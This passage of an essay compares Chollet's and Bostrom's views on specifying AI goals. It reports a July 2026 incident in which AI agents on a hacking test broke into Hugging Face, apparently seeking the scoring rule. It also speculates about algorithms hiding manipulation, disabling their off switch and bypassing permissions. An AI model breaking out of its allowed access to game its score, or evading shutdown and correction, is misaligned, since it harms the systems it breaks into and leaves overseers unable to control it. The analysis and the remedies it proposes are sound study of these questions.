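If people build machines that pursue goals, a lot depends on whether the right people can set and change those goals. Chollet told Fridman that he would feel uncomfortable if companies deliberately steered their users' opinions, even for good reasons. He wanted users to choose the algorithm's objective themselves. For example, someone might ask a video site to maximise how much they learn instead of how long they watch. A thumbs-up button would not be enough, because it lets users react to recommendations but not change what the algorithm optimises for.

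Fridman objected that somebody would still have to decide what counts as learning. He was glad he had watched a documentary about people who believe the Earth is flat, because he had learned a lot from it. Other viewers might find it worthless. Chollet hoped that the algorithm would also factor in accuracy, but accuracy doesn't settle this case, since a film can report false beliefs accurately. So people can fully control a setting marked "learning" and still not get what they wanted from it.

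Chollet compared a good algorithm to a coach or an assistant, and said that users who felt manipulated should be able to switch to another one. This would protect people who noticed the manipulation and were still free to leave. An algorithm that maximised the time people spent with it could increase that time by making the manipulation harder to notice and the algorithm harder to leave, just as disabling its switch would help the translating machine achieve its goal.

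When Fridman asked how hard it would be to give algorithms human values, Chollet described the problem as objective function engineering. He expected that as software took over the rest of machine learning, people would concentrate on deciding what a system should aim for, and that "loss function engineer" would probably become a job title. A loss function is the quantity a learning system is trained to minimise. The problem is close to the one Bostrom warned about, that it may be hard to give an AI the intended goal, but Chollet saw it as a branch of engineering that would grow along with the technology. He did not say what would happen if AI became powerful before engineers learned to specify its goals well.

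### Agents and their scoring rule

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR judged that the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the test was scored. Because people had supplied both the test and the scoring, the agents could do harm without a value system of their own in Chollet's sense. They needed only a task from outside, a reason to care about their performance and enough access to act.

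The incident reveals much less about the agents' final goals. If MacIntyre's chess pupil broke into the teacher's desk to find out how she awards points, the child might want candy, praise or the satisfaction of a high score. Any of these would be a reason to look in the desk. The agents may likewise have valued the score for its own sake or as a means to something else. Or training may have given them a habit of looking for whatever scores their work, with no further goal behind it.

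To tell these possibilities apart, researchers could run the same task with no score, or with a score that had no consequences, and see whether the agents still looked for the scoring rule. They could also publish the rule in advance. Agents trying only to understand the rule would then have no reason to break in, while agents trying to raise their score might still do so if it helped. The incident also doesn't show that the agents would seek money or power in general, since information about scoring is useful to almost anyone taking a test.

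Chollet could reply that the fault lay in the goals and permissions people gave the agents. People built agents that could hack, set them a hacking task and did not confine them well enough. The agents were tools that people managed badly. This reply is right about responsibility, and it suggests sensible remedies. Developers can restrict what an agent can access, require a person to approve risky actions, and make staying within limits part of the goal.

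But someone who gives this reply can no longer say that people have to engineer the danger deliberately, because mistakes in goals and permissions are enough to create it. These mistakes do more harm as the agents become more capable. Bostrom could accept almost all of this, but he would add that a sufficiently capable machine might bypass its permissions, and that people could then no longer correct them.

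Chollet and Bostrom would still disagree about when to prepare. Chollet told Carroll that it was rather pointless to plan for the risks of something completely unknown, and that people would start making real progress on handling AGI once they began to have it. Precautions designed for an imaginary machine may well be useless for a real one. But some questions can be settled without knowing how the machine works, such as who may switch it off and which networks it can reach. Waiting also risks letting a system spread before people notice its problems. Chollet himself complained to Fridman in 2019 that very few people realised anything was wrong with their newsfeeds, which were already in use around the world.
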